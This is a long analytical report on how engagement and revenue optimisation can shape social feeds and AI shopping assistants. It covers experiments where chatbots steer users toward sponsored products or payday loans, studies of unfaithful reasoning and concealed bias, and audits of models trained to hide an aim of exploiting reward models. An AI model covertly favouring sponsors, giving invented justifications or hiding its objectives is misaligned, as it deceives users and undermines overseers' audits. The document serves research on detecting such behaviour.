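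In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in people's X feeds. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the opposing party or to democratic norms. For a week, it moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth toward the opposing party rose by 2.1 degrees among people who saw fewer of these posts and fell by 2.5 among people who saw more. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

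Engagement didn't change significantly, but with 1,256 participants the experiment could have missed a change. The reshare rate was about twice as high among users who saw more hostile posts (1.07%) as in their control group (0.52%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore make a feed more hostile just by showing more political posts, which complicates the usual explanation that it spreads hostility because hostility gets clicks.

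*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of alternative feeds so far. Around the 2024 US election, the researchers assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts that a classifier judged compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, or political posts that both Republicans and Democrats were expected to find valuable.

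The table shows the average effects of the five alternatives:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of users' experience | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |

The researchers found no effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The fall in hostility was tiny and only just statistically significant. Fewer than half of the participants answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts skewed the results. Their extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, authors might start writing posts to suit it, as they did with Facebook's, and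 the effect could be larger.

The increase on X is the most surprising result. If X's algorithm had already been maximizing the time people spent there, changing it should have reduced that time. As Stray and colleagues note, one can't assume that every platform has already made all the changes that would benefit both society and the business. But prosocial changes don't always make a platform more pleasant to use. Adding news reduced hostility but worsened users' experience, while promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones reduced hostility without significantly worsening it.

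A two-month experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) had a similar outcome. The researchers tested a feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters against an engagement-based feed and a chronological one. Their feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

### Amazon's stand-ins for profit

All these feeds were tuned to users' reactions. The closest precedent for commercial steering that shoppers can't see is a reported change to Amazon's product search. The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019) relied on unnamed people who had worked on the project.

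Amazon's search algorithm weighs more than 100 variables, such as shipping speed, customer ratings and recent sales. Retail executives reportedly wanted to add "contribution profit", which is what remains from a sale after costs such as shipping and advertising. The search team objected that this would go against the customer's interest. Amazon's lawyers rejected the idea because European regulators had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the lawyers feared similar trouble.

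So the company added profit to the tests rather than to the algorithm itself. Engineers already ran an A/B test of each proposed variable for several weeks, and the dashboard that showed unit sales now also showed profitability. If a variable lowered profitability, a review committee sent the engineers back. One insider called the variables that passed "proxies" for profit, although an outsider might not recognize them as such.

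Suppose engineers propose a ranking variable that favours light products. It would tend to raise profit because light parcels cost less to ship, but it looks like an ordinary measure of convenience and may even be one. Suppose they propose 40 variables that don't measure profit directly, half of which raise profit by 0.2% each while the other half lower it by the same amount. If the committee ignores profit and accepts them all, the effects roughly cancel out. If it rejects every variable that lowers profit, the remaining 20 raise it by about 4%, even though the algorithm doesn't contain profit as a variable.

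Amazon denied the report. A spokeswoman said the company had "not changed the criteria we use to rank search results to include profitability". She said Amazon looks at long-term profitability, among other metrics, when it tests new features, but doesn't decide on that metric alone. As an example, she said Amazon had made products with same-day delivery easier to find even though this reduced profit.

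Both accounts could be largely true. If profit was only a metric in the tests, it was never one of the ranking criteria, but the tests could still have favoured profitable products. The accounts mainly disagree about how much weight the committee gave to profit. New variables also had to improve other metrics, such as unit sales, which gave shoppers some protection. The newspaper's sources didn't know how much the change had helped Amazon's own brands, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it harmed shoppers, if at all.

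The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023) recalls the outlet's 2021 investigation of Amazon's rankings. Using only whether a product was an Amazon brand, the investigation could predict whether it took the top spot 70% of the time. Star ratings and the number of reviews were weaker predictors. Amazon denied favouring its brands and said that these spots, most of which carried a "featured from our brands" label, were "merchandising placements", not search results. The finding fits a preference for profitable products, but a direct rule to promote Amazon's brands would produce the same pattern.

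Litigation hasn't settled the matter. The FTC (2023), the US competition and consumer protection agency, alleges in its complaint that Amazon degraded its search results with advertisements and with recommendation boxes that put its own brands above other products. In a less redacted version quoted by Courthouse News, the agency alleges that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, ordered more advertisements in 2016 because the profits outweighed the sales lost by making shopping worse. Amazon says the suit is wrong on the facts and the law. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, the trial is due to start in late March 2027, although the parties are arguing over a delay. Even a verdict against Amazon on these points would not necessarily establish that its engineers used other measures as stand-ins for profit.

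### From ranking products to writing advice

The method attributed to Amazon would work unchanged on a chatbot, since a company can choose between finished models by profit as easily as by return visits. Facebook's experience with MSI also applies to chatbots. A company that replaces a bad metric with a more thoughtful one may still over-optimise it, particularly if the company then refuses changes that lower the new metric.

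Correcting a chatbot is likely to be harder than correcting a feed. Facebook could reduce the influence of the angry-face reaction by changing one number, because its feed kept predictions of users' reactions separate from how much each reaction counted. A company can't adjust a preference in a language model's weights this way, so it has to retrain the model or restore an earlier one, as OpenAI did.

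A feed also can't promote an outrageous post until somebody writes one, and Polish and Spanish parties took time to learn what the new formula rewarded. A language model writes the content itself, so training it on a metric changes the content directly. But chatbot users usually say what they want, which gives developers evidence that feeds mostly lack. If a shopper asks for the cheapest comfortable headphones, developers can judge the answer against that request, even if the company's metric doesn't measure that.

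The biggest difference between a shop ranking and an AI assistant is that the assistant gives reasons for its recommendations. Amazon's results page puts a product first without making a case for it, and the shopper can scroll down to its competitors. If training has favoured light headphones because they are cheap to ship, an assistant may recommend a pair as "light enough to travel with". That would be true, and perhaps useful, but it would not be why the assistant favoured that pair, and the assistant might never mention a heavier pair that suited the shopper better.

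The feed experiments can't show how much damage this would do. They measured feelings about political parties, time spent and enjoyment, but not whether anyone made a worse decision. Their small effects are therefore little reassurance about purchases, where an assistant could cost the shopper money by changing a single choice.

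## Labelled sponsorship and preferences learned in training

A headphone maker that wants an assistant to sell more of its headphones can buy a labelled ad under the assistant's answer. It can also pay the company behind the assistant to add an instruction to the system prompt to favour its products. Or it can offer that company a higher commission. If the company trains the model on commission revenue, the model will learn to recommend the headphones that earn it more commission more often, without being instructed to. These arrangements are easy to confuse, and a safeguard against one may not work against another.

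| | Labelled ad beside the answer | Instruction to favour a sponsor | Learned commercial preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | An advertiser, per view or click | A sponsor, by contract or commission | Possibly nobody for any one recommendation; the company gains sales, commission or return visits |
| Where the influence sits | In a separate ad system | In text the model receives with each conversation | In the model's weights |
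| Can a label mark it? | Yes | Yes, because the company knows which products it named | Only with a general notice about how the company trained the model |
| Can the company switch it off? | Yes, by not showing the ad | Yes, by deleting the instruction | Only by retraining the model or restoring an older one |
| Who could discover it? | Any user | Anyone who sees the prompt, or an outsider who compares many answers | Staff who know what the training rewarded, or an outsider who compares many answers |

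Labels on individual answers can't work for a preference learned in training. In the earlier commission example, training raised the share of shoppers who were recommended one pair of headphones from 50% to 73%. Out of every 100 shoppers, 50 would have got that recommendation anyway and 23 get it because of the commission, but nobody can tell which shoppers are in which group.

An instruction can also turn into a learned preference. The model behind Meta's AI characters learned to use emojis from the conversations it trained on. If a company trained its next model on conversations held under a sponsor's instruction, the model could likewise learn to favour the sponsor, and deleting the instruction would no longer remove that preference.

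### Ads in ChatGPT

The largest test of labelled ads in a chatbot is in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company started showing ads on 9 February 2026 to logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) put their reach at 89 countries and their annualised revenue at $1 billion as of 31 August.

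OpenAI has also been opening ChatGPT to more advertisers. Hale (2026) reports in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* that OpenAI gave Amazon's advertisers access in September. According to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, OpenAI has signed deals with two companies whose software lets advertisers set budgets and place bids.

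ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer, labelled and visually separated from it. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. It doesn't show ads to people it believes are under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and tools.

An auction decides which ad appears in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, written for advertisers, describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance and suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI doesn't give the exact formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. If one advertiser bids $3 with a score of 0.9 and another bids $5 with a score of 0.5, the first wins with 2.7 against 2.5. It pays only what it needed to beat the second, about $2.78 per click.

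The ad system is itself optimised. It picks ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can have it aim for clicks or later events such as purchases. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets the conversation as part of this process. Such a model could learn to sell very effectively, but its output would still appear in a box that the user can recognise as an ad.

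*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares how several other companies' products separate ads from answers. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answer too, but introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. Google can place ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI Overviews that top its search results. The closer an ad is to the answer's text, the more readers need its label to tell the two apart.

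### What OpenAI's promise covers

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company also says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI says on the help page that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its responses. By default, the chat model can't see the ad under its answer. This arrangement rules out a sponsor's instruction in ChatGPT's prompt, and outsiders can partly check it. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found ChatGPT's ads below the response and separate from its text.

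Keeping the ad system and the chat model separate when answering doesn't guarantee that their training was separate, though. The chat model could have no information about today's ads and still have a preference it learned in an earlier round of training. The statement that OpenAI optimises answers for helpfulness does apply to training, and on a natural reading it rules out using ad revenue as a reward. But OpenAI has to measure helpfulness somehow, and its measures have included thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits.

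The pledge about time spent does not cover how often people return. An update could shorten every conversation and still bring people back on more days, which would give OpenAI more chances to show ads. OpenAI valued return visits before ChatGPT had ads, and each visit from a free user now earns money more directly.

Ad performance could also influence answers without any advertiser being involved. OpenAI uses the current conversation, including ChatGPT's own replies, to choose ads, so what the model writes affects which ads fit. Suppose two candidate models are equally helpful, but one mentions something the user could buy in 30% of its answers and the other in 33%. If ads fit only those answers, the second model creates 10% more openings for ads. A company that included ad revenue in its launch tests would tend to choose the second model, much as Amazon's engineers reportedly used profit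 to decide which ranking variables to keep.

Choosing a model this way would break the promise to optimise for what is most helpful, even though every ad would still carry a label and no advertiser would have changed an answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this. But users would need assurance that engagement data and ad results can't be used to train the chat model or choose between versions, and the help page doesn't address this.

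In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These results are reassuring about how people react to visible ads, but they can't show whether the answers above the ads have changed, because users who don't notice a change have no reason to trust ChatGPT less.

### Commitments in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution

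OpenAI makes a broader commitment in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the section "No other objectives" sets out the aim of optimising answers for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Unlike the promise about ads, this commitment explicitly concerns optimisation, and it covers revenue from any source.

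The word "non-beneficial" lets OpenAI decide which time on the site is good for the user. The distinction is sensible, since an hour spent learning calculus isn't wasted. But a company that counts return visits as evidence of benefit could train its models to increase them and believe it was keeping its commitment.

The commitment also concerns intentions, but a model can learn a preference that nobody intended. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec. It says it treats such cases as serious bugs, and it has released test scenarios to look for them. A scenario test can catch an answer that breaks a rule, but it may miss an assistant that recommends one of two equally good products 73% of the time, because each answer may be acceptable by itself.

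Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* plays a similar role for Claude, and Anthropic says it uses the document in training. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is "central to Anthropic's commercial success", which the company needs to fund its research. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to the document, and says it will report such gaps openly, for example in the reports it publishes with new models.

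Both documents describe the behaviour a company is aiming for, but outsiders can't learn from statements like these which rewards the company used or which numbers it used to decide on a launch. OpenAI says the Model Spec isn't a complete account of its training.

OpenAI's commitment never to compromise objectivity through system messages is also limited to the company's own products. A travel site that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model writes its own system prompt and may have its own sponsors.

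### What US law requires

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, in chatbots as well as in magazines. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Leaving out a fact can be deceptive too.

*Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the FTC's guidance to AI assistants. The agency objects when an ad looks like an impartial ranking but the order depends on undisclosed payments. It also objects to ads that hide important information, make unfair price comparisons or wear people down with repeated prompts. Any necessary disclosure must be clear and conspicuous.

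A labelled ad fits these rules easily. An assistant that followed a sponsor's instruction while presenting its advice as impartial would probably break them. It is less clear how the rules apply to a preference learned in training. If a company trained its assistant on commission revenue and then advertised it as unbiased, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, since payments would have shaped a ranking that looked objective. If the company had trained it on return visits instead, it would have no payment to disclose, even if the advice had become worse.

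Rules that require companies to identify AI don't fill this gap. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but a shopper who sees that notice still doesn't learn who profits from the advice.

Labels can also get lost when an AI agent does the shopping. Agents call outside tools, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some tools return ads along with their results. The user sees the ad and its label only if the model passes them on. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads on only 579 of 101,363 open servers that offer tools for agents, but just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they examined carried an explicit sponsored label. They propose that tools mark each ad in a separate data field, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model wrote.

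In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights goes further and proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align models. This separation could keep ad results out of a model's rewards, but it would have to cover launch tests as well.

### Steering shoppers by instruction

Several recent experiments show how strongly a commercially motivated chatbot can influence people's choices. In all of them, researchers told existing models what to promote, so the experiments don't show that training on engagement or revenue has made any model steer people.

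Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from a real catalogue, which they would receive after the study. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they could identify the promoted ones:

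| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%, so position alone had little effect. The difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot wasn't statistically significant. People's choices changed when the chatbot argued for particular books. This supports keeping paid material out of the answer, as OpenAI says it does, although ChatGPT's ads are labelled and the placements in the experiment were not.

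Labels and a warning lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, which also wasn't statistically significant. Going by the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. Even a 12-point fall would leave the chatbot with most of its influence.

Most participants did not notice the persuasion. Only 22.3% reported any bias when the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books, though those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. When the chatbot was told to be subtle, participants chose a third fewer sponsored books and detection roughly halved. A company that trained a model on both sales and complaints might push it towards a similar compromise.

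User ratings would have been a poor way to detect steering. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

The researchers also offered participants $1 in place of the book. Roughly a third kept the book, and persuasion made no significant difference to that share. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition, or about one in seven of those who had kept theirs. Salvi and colleagues stress that most people stood by their choice. But the test was lenient. A poor choice of free book cost participants nothing, and because sponsorship was assigned at random, the promoted books were no worse on average than the others.

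### The more expensive flight

Wu and colleagues tested a sharper conflict, in which the sponsored option was a worse deal for the user. They asked 23 models to act as a booking assistant for a site that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't order them to. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

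Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain the results.

Models favoured the sponsor more often when the user seemed well off. On average they recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of privileged users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. These flights offered nothing in return for the extra money, though the difference may reflect a reasonable assumption that richer people care less about price.

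Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Just Ask for a Table*, using ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. The basic finding therefore holds for a largely new set of models.

The exact percentages are less certain. GPT-4o judged which flight each answer recommended. When two other models judged the same answers from the open models, the averages were 65% and 71%. An early version of the replication produced a rate of 4.7% because the judging model used up its word limit before giving a verdict. Whether a particular model's rate is above or below 50% may depend partly on the judge.

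A model instructed to favour sponsors may respond less to the size of a commission than one trained on commission. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo how much commission the site would earn and how wealthy the user was. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed its recommendations. At a 1% commission, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations from 15% to 93%. The model was following a hint to favour sponsors and took some account of what the user could afford, but it wasn't maximising revenue. Training on revenue should make a model respond to the size of the payment, as the Alibaba researchers' model did with higher bids only after training.

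### Asking for the cheapest option

Maier and colleagues also tried adding a short request to the user's message. The table shows the share of sponsored recommendations that remained:

| User's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
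| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title attributes the improvement to the table, but the most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well, so the clear criterion probably accounts for most of the effect. The result is still useful because anyone can write such a request, and it worked better than the researchers' attempts to fix GPT-4o through the system prompt. Telling that model to put customers first only reduced its rate from 45% to 26%.

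These requests would help less against a learned preference, because there is no instruction for the model to ignore. Asking for the cheapest product would work if training had made the model favour expensive ones, but not if it had to choose between two pairs of headphones at the same price. Shoppers also often want qualities that are harder to check than price, such as good sound or a comfortable fit.

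In a more worrying test from the replication, the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that asking for a comparison wouldn't protect these users, who are in no position to shop around. But they tried the extra requests only on flights, so it isn't known whether a similar request would help a distressed borrower.

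The lending figures may also be somewhat too high. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as a promotion. They estimate from 30 replies that such mistakes affect less than 2% of cases, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. Even at that rate, most replies would have promoted the loans.

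### Disclosing the intent to persuade

The labels in the book experiment showed people which products were sponsored. A fuller disclosure can also explain the chatbot's goal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults, each of whom discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it.

Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, it rose by practically the same amount, 13.1 points. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

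This disclosure halved the effect, whereas the labels and warning in the book experiment reduced the persuading chatbot's lead over chance by only about a seventh. The two results are compatible, because reading that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose is more alarming than seeing the word "Sponsored", and shoppers may not mind a promoted book if the description appeals to them. People may also resist political persuasion more than sales talk. Since the policy experiment disclosed the intent, the method and the concealment together, it can't show which mattered most.

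Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could disclose the instructions because they had written them. A company whose model learned a preference from sales data would have no such text to disclose. It could tell users that it trained the model partly on sales, but it might not know which products or arguments the model learned to favour. The researchers also warn that disclosures depend on the honesty of the company that writes them, and recommend making disclosures binding and open to audit.

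### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had to talk about a subject the researchers had chosen, whereas in everyday use the subject has to come up on its own. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they told one group's assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally.

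Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation that openly argued against the user's view moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

The effect was small in large part because the assistant had few opportunities to mention basic income. The researchers had picked a topic that connects easily to jobs and money, and added economic news and suggested questions when too few people raised it, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned it. The lack of opportunities doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If the instruction affected only the 60% who saw basic income mentioned, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations on average, less than a sixth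 of the effect of one open conversation. Passing remarks, made at most once in a conversation, seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots. Their conclusion is persuasive where an assistant has to slip politics into conversations about other things. It is less reassuring about shopping, because someone who asks which headphones to buy has already raised the subject.

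## Whether an unstated objective can be found

A shopper who suspects that an assistant favours certain headphones can ask why it recommended them, but an assistant with a learned commercial preference would probably still cite comfort and battery life.

### How a stated reason can differ from the cause

In its basic form, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights after each answer by an amount proportional to

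$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and the second factor is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. The baseline $b$ is typically the average reward for the model's answers to the same question, so answers with above-average reward become more common. The reward is a single number, so an extra 0.1 for commission has the same effect on the weights as an extra 0.1 for helpfulness.

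The update makes the whole text of the answer more likely, including its reasons. If the answer recommends the high-commission pair because it is "light and comfortable", training strengthens both the recommendation and the justification. The model learned such justifications from human-written reviews and advice, which seldom mention the assistant's commission. If it occasionally wrote "this pair earns us more", that would probably put off some buyers, and training on sales would make the sentence even rarer.

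Reasoning that a model writes before its answer has a similar weakness. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studies training that scores only the final answer. It cuts the model's reasoning short at successive points and measures how much the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the removed part had little influence on it. Adding rewards for the reasoning itself strengthened the link between reasoning and answer without reducing accuracy. But such a reward ties the answer to the reasons the model writes down, and the model may leave out commission.

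### No access, omission and concealment

A model may have no access to the learned preference behind its recommendation, because the computation that produces its explanations doesn't draw on that preference. It may have access but mention the preference only when asked. Or it may conceal the preference by denying it when asked, even though other prompts can get the model to reveal it. A direct question helps if the model is only omitting the preference. A denial is harder to interpret, because a model without access would also deny the preference.

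Experiments with planted preferences suggest that models have partial access to their own unstated preferences, and that training can improve it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,000 choices made by 100 fictional characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats according to random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The weights never appeared in the training data. After fine-tuning, the weights GPT-4o reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights implied by its choices, up from 0.10 before. Training it to report the weights of some characters raised the correlation to 0.74 for the others.

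A preference can also guide a model's choices before the model can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. They think the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network, where the parts that produce the reports could use them. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report accurately.

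The questions in both experiments were about named attributes that the model could see in each choice. A model trained on commission might never see a commission rate. It could learn to favour one brand without having any information about why training rewarded that brand. Even if it knew its own preferences perfectly, it could then report that it favours the brand, but not that commission is the reason.

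### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test written reasoning by adding a misleading hint to a question and looking for cases where the hint changes the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases in open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases.

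These figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. The study looked for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting to following it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while another method rated 82.6% as faithful. The two disagreed most about hints that invited sycophancy. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints without a matching rise in disclosure.

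A hint should be easier to report than a learned preference, because the hint is in the prompt. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied biases that come from the model itself. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on each side half the time. Estimates fell on the side that benefited the good cause about 90% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 58% for GPT-5.6.

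Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that it was aiming for the donation. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet, but they adjusted their assumptions until the estimate reached the good side of the bet. Betley and colleagues conclude that such a model is either unaware of what it is doing or aware and dishonest, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Another of their tests measured something closer to a commercial preference. A user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

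A model can also give opposite verdicts on identical facts and justify both. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had Claude Sonnet 4 judge 2,500 loan applications in two versions that differed in the applicant's religion. The model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decisions on the two versions differed, it cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. It called one applicant's debts an insurmountable problem in one version and an acceptable risk in the other.

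These models gave plausible reasons that a reader would have no cause to doubt, as did the simulated therapist whose scratchpad presented harmful advice as good for the user. Visible reasoning can reveal that something influenced an answer, but recent studies find it too incomplete to rule out such an influence.

### Searching for a hidden aim

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to keep that aim secret, then had four teams investigate it without telling them the aim. Three of the teams found it. The study also introduced a way to get around the model's secrecy by having it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Training the assistant to keep a secret may not affect what the model writes as the user.

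Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic later had AI agents investigate the same model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the aim 13% of the time, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. In one run, an agent examined the model's internal activity, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. Success depended heavily on tools for reading internal activity and searching the training data, which outsiders usually don't have. The agents' designers had also used this model during development, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar one.

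*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test made up of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, and trained not to confess it. An investigating agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour within ten guesses 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read the models' internal activity did less well here than in Anthropic's audit.

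Success depended more on how the researchers had planted the behaviour than on most of the tools. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% of the time with the hardest, which had learned from examples of it and had been trained more strongly not to confess. A model trained on sales would also learn from examples, without reading a description of its preference. But it would not have been deliberately trained to deny that preference, and newer models would probably outperform the investigator used here, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model.

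Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra weights that make a model describe its own learned behaviours. The method succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. On a reconstruction of the model from Marks and colleagues, it revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it. But the model never stated that it was trying to please reward models, which was the aim behind all 52 behaviours. Similarly, an auditor might find a dozen products that a shopping assistant favours and still not know that it favours them because they earn commission.

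### What an outsider can test

Outsiders usually can't add weights to a commercial model or search its training data, but they can ask it questions. Shoppers seldom notice steering in a single conversation, so evidence has to come from comparing many answers.

The most informative test compares a model's answers to two questions that differ in only one detail. A tester could describe two pairs of headphones, ask for a recommendation, then swap the brand names and ask again. If the model recommends the same brand both times, the name is affecting its recommendation. Repeating the test with the headphones in reverse order matters too, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

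Pairing also saves a great deal of work, because only the pairs in which the decision changes provide evidence. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs, and the swap changes the decision in favour of a brand 60 times and against it 30 times. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, compares those two counts:

$$\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10$$

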